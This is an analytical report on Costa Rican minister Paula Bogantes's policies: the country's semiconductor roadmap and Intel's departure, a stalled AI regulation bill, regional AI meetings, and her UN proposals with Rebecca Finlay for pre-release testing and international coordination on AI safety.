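The semiconductor policy grew out of the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside US$52.7 billion to boost chip production. Costa Rica became a partner under the act in July 2023, according to AméricaEconomía's *Costa Rica plans to become regional semiconductor hub*. The partnership didn't entitle it to a share of that money. Centroamérica360 reported that the US State Department began by reviewing Costa Rica's industry, regulations, workforce and infrastructure, and would then decide on further cooperation.

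Costa Rica presented its national semiconductor roadmap on 21 March 2024 to an audience including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The roadmap covers talent, incentives, investment attraction and better regulation, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Unveils Strategy to Become Global Semiconductor Hub* (2024). The title page of the roadmap, *Hoja de ruta para el fortalecimiento del ecosistema de semiconductores* (2024), shows that it was written by COMEX, the foreign trade ministry.

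MICITT's role in semiconductors is smaller and more general. OECD's *Understanding the policy and regulatory landscape* calls it a key player because it governs science, technology and innovation. But PROCOMER, the trade promotion agency, manages the free trade zones and matches companies with business partners. COMEX and PROCOMER made up Costa Rica's delegation to the SEMICON West trade fair in October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Costa Rica Showcased Its Strength at the World's Leading Semiconductor Industry Fair* (2025). Bogantes knows the field from her years in investment promotion, but as minister she contributes mostly to the conditions around the industry, such as research policy and telecommunications.

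PROCOMER runs the Skill Forward training programme with companies, universities and a business association. It offers certificates that take three to six months, and public money covers most of the cost. So far, 60 professionals have earned a certificate in very-large-scale integration, the design of chips with huge numbers of transistors, according to La República's *Programa capacitará a profesionales en semiconductores y servicios corporativos* (2026). That is a small number, although chip design teams don't need thousands of people. Courses in analogue and advanced digital circuits have also started.

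*País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías* (Murillo, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Costa Rica also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate allied countries' work on critical technologies, including semiconductors and AI.

### What Costa Rica makes, and what Intel moved

Engineers design a chip, a fabrication plant prints its circuits onto silicon wafers, and an assembly and test plant cuts up the wafers, packages the chips and checks that they work. Costa Rica has design and engineering work and, until recently, had large-scale assembly and testing at Intel. Fabrication is the most expensive of these stages, and the country has no plant that fabricates processors.

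Costa Rica hosts more than a dozen semiconductor companies. Besides Intel, PROCOMER's *Costa Rica showcases its potential to be developed as a semiconductor hub* lists Qorvo, which makes radio frequency filters; Teradyne, which provides testing systems; and R&D Altanova, which makes advanced circuit boards.

Intel has now left assembly in Costa Rica twice. In 2014 it closed its plant, cutting 1,500 jobs but keeping about 1,000 people in engineering and design (The Tico Times, *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers*, 2014). It later returned and invested about US$1.5 billion between 2020 and 2023. Naranjo (2025) calculated in *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* that exports of "transformation services", the trade category for this kind of processing, rose from around US$114 million a year to US$750 million.

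In July 2025, sixteen months after the roadmap's launch, Intel announced in *Steps in the Right Direction* that it would consolidate its Costa Rican assembly and testing into its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. It didn't disclose how many jobs would go. Nearshore Americas' *Intel to Downscale Manufacturing in Costa Rica, Axing Thousands of Jobs* reported that Intel had employed over 3,400 people in the country in 2024. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Economic Blow as Intel, Pfizer, and Qorvo Announce Restructuring* reported that Intel said more than 2,000 engineering and corporate jobs would remain. The difference is about 1,400, so the "thousands" in the Nearshore Americas headline looks too high.

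Both times the engineers stayed and the factory work left, which is a reasonable argument for training chip designers, as Skill Forward does. But Skill Forward's courses are for professionals and probably won't help many of the plant's former technicians.

### The link to AI chips

Costa Rica's documented connection to AI hardware is limited. *Intel moves Costa Rica production to Vietnam* (Da, 2026) reports that the lines Intel moved to Ho Chi Minh City included assembly, packaging and testing of high-end server chips for data centres. Data centres run AI systems among many other things, so Costa Rica did have a place in that supply chain. But a server chip isn't necessarily an AI chip, and *Intel pulls back from Costa Rica in fresh blow to manufacturing hub* (IntelliNews, 2025) notes that Intel was struggling to compete with Nvidia and AMD, which had gained from the AI boom.

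The move was complete by May 2026, and Intel's remaining work in Costa Rica is engineering and corporate services. Pax Silica lets the government take part in discussions about AI supply chains, but Costa Rica joined a month after the server chip lines had left.

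## Her views on AI risk, regulation and international cooperation

For her first three years as minister, Bogantes talked about AI mainly in terms of ethics, public services and competitiveness. In 2026 she turned to testing and proof of safety, first at the UN in July and then in a September Fortune article with Rebecca Finlay (2026), *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. Finlay runs Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The rules Bogantes and Finlay want go well beyond anything in Costa Rica, where two AI bills seem to have stalled in the Assembly.

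### What she has said since 2023

At the UNESCO event in early 2023, Bogantes said that AI was already helping people solve problems more effectively and more fairly, and that its challenges needed a proactive and ethical response, according to Centroamérica360. Q Costa Rica reported that MICITT's early goals for the strategy included using AI responsibly, raising productivity and making Costa Rica Central America's AI hub.

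That mix hardly changed until 2026. In December 2025 Bogantes told a regional meeting that AI must always serve people, and that her ministry promoted AI that modernises the state and helps local development, according to the IDB. In the last months of Chaves's presidency, she described AI to Latin Times as a key step towards a more competitive country. Bogantes and Salazar called AI "strategic infrastructure" in *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*, their slides for a 2026 forum on sustainable development, and wrote that governing it starts with modernising the state. In these statements, safe AI mostly means fair and well-run AI. None of them deals with AI that escapes human control or helps someone make a weapon.

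In her opening speech in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Bogantes said, "The world does not need more AI principles," according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She argued that it lacked a common way to prove that anyone was applying them. She also spoke about AI agents, which act for people or institutions across several platforms. She wanted governments to be able to identify an agent, trace who had authorised it and revoke its permissions.

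Bogantes and Finlay opened their September article with the news that several AI companies' chief executives wanted slower development because of risks "from loss of control to cyberattacks to bioterrorism". They added a warning from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, that many financial institutions now depend on the same few AI models, so one exploited weakness could spread quickly. They received these warnings "with wariness, but not with surprise".

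Her emphasis did change, but the only evidence that she is now mainly worried about severe risks is one co-written article that reports other people's warnings. The different occasions may also explain some of the change, since the December meeting was about AI in government and the Geneva session was about safety. Her move from principles to verification is better supported, because she argued for it in her own speech.

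### What Bill 23.771 would require

Vanessa Castro and four other deputies introduced the bill on 30 May 2023. The Assembly's science committee approved a rewritten version on 12 September 2024, a month before MICITT launched the strategy. That version, in Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2024), has 18 articles and uses four risk levels much like the strategy's. Its main rules are:

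- Some uses would be illegal, such as emotion recognition at work and systems that manipulate people's behaviour.
- High-risk systems, for example in medical devices or the energy supply, would need an impact assessment before use, as well as human oversight, activity logs and strong cybersecurity.
- Providers would have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and disclose deepfakes.
- Developers and users of AI would have to assess its effects on human rights before putting it into operation, and send the results to MICITT and to SUTEL, the telecommunications regulator.

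The bill's duty to assess human rights has no risk threshold. Read literally, it would require a shop that wanted a spam filter to send MICITT an assessment, although the bill elsewhere exempts spam filters from specific restrictions. The bill also defines "algorithmic responsibility" oddly, assigning responsibility to AI agents, meaning the computer systems themselves, while the strategy assigns it to people or legal entities. This is a serious flaw in a law about accountability, but it is probably a drafting mistake, because the bill's principles make developers and operators responsible.

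MICITT would become the governing body for AI and would register, supervise and audit AI systems. It would have to ask SUTEL for a technical opinion on matters in that regulator's field, and could depart from that opinion only by giving reasons of public order or national interest. But the article on sanctions is a single sentence that leaves any damage to existing law, so MICITT would have no new fine to impose on a company running a prohibited system.

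In a favourable reply to the committee, MICITT welcomed its leading role and the link to the national strategy, and asked the deputies to specify where the money would come from. The committee's version still has no source of funding. MICITT stands to gain powers from the bill, and ministries usually like such bills, so its reply is weak evidence that the text is good. The economy ministry found parts of the text too general and imprecise. The committee acknowledged legal gaps and tried to fill them by rewriting the text. It voted before the Assembly's technical services had given their opinion.

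The Costa Rica Institute of Technology, a public university, was instead concerned about its independence, which the constitution guarantees to public universities. In July 2025 its lawyers advised it to oppose the bill because MICITT might interfere in teaching and research. The institute's council partly disagreed. On 13 August it concluded that the bill didn't directly affect university autonomy but that someone could later interpret MICITT's broad functions that way, according to Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025). It asked for a clause to rule out that interpretation. The council's position is more convincing, since the lawyers hadn't identified any provision that interferes with universities today, and the clause would have almost no downside.

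The title of the rival bill, Bill 23.919, refers to promoting AI rather than regulating it. The bill would set up a commission of several institutions to develop AI and a committee to advise on ethics, technology and science. It won a committee majority on 6 March 2025. Bill 23.771 had been on the full Assembly's agenda since October 2024, and Bill 23.919 was also on it by summer 2025. Neither appears to have become law since. In 2026, Bogantes and Finlay chose the strategy as their Costa Rican example for other countries.

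### The regional meetings

Costa Rica has been an active host of meetings on AI, though it's hard to find much that governments agreed at them. On 4 and 5 December 2025, the government and the IDB held a regional dialogue on AI in San José, with authorities from more than 20 countries. The aim was to advance a regional roadmap for responsible AI in the public sector, which delegations worked on in subregional groups. The IDB published its account during the meeting, so it covers the aims but not the outcome.

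The meeting on 26 May 2026 was more political. Costa Rica convened it as the Regional Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance for Latin America and the Caribbean, and Bogantes Zamora and Salazar had presented it as a way to bring a joint regional voice to the UN in July. Salazar Canelos, the UN's coordinator in Costa Rica, later wrote in *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs* that it had helped articulate a Latin American perspective that reflects cultural relevance and respect for national sovereignty. He didn't mention a declaration or commitments by individual governments, so the meeting probably produced a shared position at most.

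A month later, governments approved a more definite text, the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), at a ministerial summit in the Dominican Republic supported by UNESCO and CAF. It includes a 2026–2027 roadmap on governance and regulation. According to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 20 countries back what appears to be the same plan, which provides for an expert group against disinformation.

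Costa Rica has had more concrete results in smaller projects. Bogantes told Latin Times that the country had brought the OECD a tool for assessing a government's progress on AI and had argued that non-members should also be able to use it. She also spoke at an IDB workshop where people from the region gave feedback on what seems to be the same tool. MICITT signed a memorandum with Chile's science ministry to join Latam-GPT, a project to build a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, according to El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*.

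### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with one resolution. The Dialogue is a regular meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It can't adopt binding rules, and its co-chairs write a summary that carries less political weight because governments don't negotiate it, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The Panel assesses the evidence. The UN selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, the United Nations (2026) announced in June.

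Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution as co-facilitators. In his speech at the Dialogue's launch, published on the United Nations website, Secretary-General António Guterres praised the two countries' permanent representatives. Europa Press' *Óscar López participa en el primer Diálogo Global de la ONU* (2026) described the Dialogue as promoted by Spain and Costa Rica. This is Costa Rica's clearest achievement in global AI governance, but much of the credit belongs to its diplomats at the UN rather than to MICITT.

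The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, though Bogantes and Finlay give the number of countries as 170. According to the IISD, a sustainable development institute, the Panel presented its first report there and warned that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

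Bogantes and Finlay co-chaired one of the four themes, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The United Nations had invited governments and other organisations to apply to be co-chairs. Their session also covered interoperability, which here means that countries with different AI rules can still understand and use each other's safety evidence.

Much of Bogantes's speech was about who gets to produce that evidence. In 2025, she said, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. She argued that whoever has the computers has more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages. Models are often less safe in languages with little digital data, and she wanted global evaluations to include Indigenous and Creole languages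 and regional variants of Spanish.

She proposed "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk levels, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. Later they could recognise each other's tests and certificates. She said she did not want identical laws, and she thought countries should be able to introduce these measures at a pace that suits their institutions.

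Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the session that a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima framework with that of ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states, had found far more similarities than gaps. But Syed Ahmed of the software company Infosys said his company had tried to use AI to map rules onto each other and failed, partly because the same word can involve different duties. In one ISO standard, he said, "transparency" means that a model is explainable, while under the EU AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. Agreement on terms by May 2027 looks possible, but agreement on what companies must do to comply will probably take longer.

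### The article with Finlay

Bogantes and Finlay published their article on 21 September 2026, and the Spanish version, *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*, followed six days later. They want developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. They also want developers to publish their safety protocols, and incidents to be monitored and reported after release. They propose several steps the UN could take immediately.

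Some of the ideas can be traced to Geneva. Bogantes had called for compatible incident reports, and Finlay credited her with making the case for a shared baseline. Finlay had put more weight on disclosure by companies and on the link between the Panel and the Dialogue. She had also asked for precautionary action on the most severe risks, which Bogantes hadn't mentioned in her speeches at the start and end of the session.

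**Testing AI models before release** is the strongest proposal and the hardest to enforce. The UN has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, so national governments would have to enforce it. By Bogantes's figures, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, so the rule would depend mostly on two governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests that they are moving further apart. Smaller countries could put some pressure on developers if enough of them jointly refused to buy untested systems.

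Bogantes and Finlay didn't say who would set the thresholds, what would happen to a model that crossed one, or who would pay for testing. Testing requires scarce experts and access to models before release. Testers paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, and few governments could afford to fund testing alone.

Safety protocols and incident reports would cost much less, because developers already have most of the information. But a company can publish a vague protocol, and it has little reason to report an embarrassing failure unless a law penalises silence. Governments would also need a common definition of an incident. Otherwise the totals would be as hard to interpret as MICITT's count of cyber incidents.

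Bogantes and Finlay argue that scientists who study AI's risks and diplomats who negotiate about them have no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel to feed the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue's "negotiating process" before May 2027. The cost would be small, mostly for staff and meeting time. But according to Global Partners Digital, the Dialogue doesn't negotiate its conclusions, so the evidence would only inform a discussion unless governments also changed the Dialogue's purpose.

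This would pose little danger to the Panel's independence if the Panel presented its findings and answered questions, or if governments suggested topics for it to study. The danger would be greater if diplomats could edit the findings. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which gives the summaries political weight but also lets governments soften them. The pressure could be worse with AI, because a few countries have most of the industry and a direct interest in the Panel's conclusions. The two authors didn't propose any safeguard. A simple one would be for the Panel to publish its report before diplomats discuss it, and to keep sole control of the text.

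The UN would build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's Recommendation, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and technical standards. This is realistic, and MICITT wrote its own strategy the same way. Governments would use the baseline as a reference, and nobody would enforce it until they put it into national law or purchasing rules. The main risk is that countries settle on whatever all these texts have in common, which is mostly broad principles. That would be at odds with Bogantes's earlier statement to the Geneva meeting that the world has enough of those.

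In Geneva, Bogantes cited the Panel's preliminary finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions on AI governance. She and Finlay want a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to help governments, researchers and civil society groups attend. Travel for a few hundred people is cheap by the standards of AI policy, but they named neither an amount nor a donor. The US$3 billion Global AI Fund Guterres has proposed is for skills, data and computing power, according to Salazar Canelos, so it would meet a different need. Funding also won't solve the visa problems Finlay mentioned in her closing remarks.

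In a cross-border sandbox, a small group of countries would test AI products together under their regulators' supervision and share the results openly. Bogantes and Finlay point to the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which financial regulators already run tests across borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had also proposed the idea in Geneva. Each regulator would keep its legal powers, so the countries would need to agree beforehand on how to share confidential data and who is responsible if a test harms someone. The main cost is skilled staff. Given the delays to its own sandbox, Costa Rica probably isn't ready to be a pilot country.
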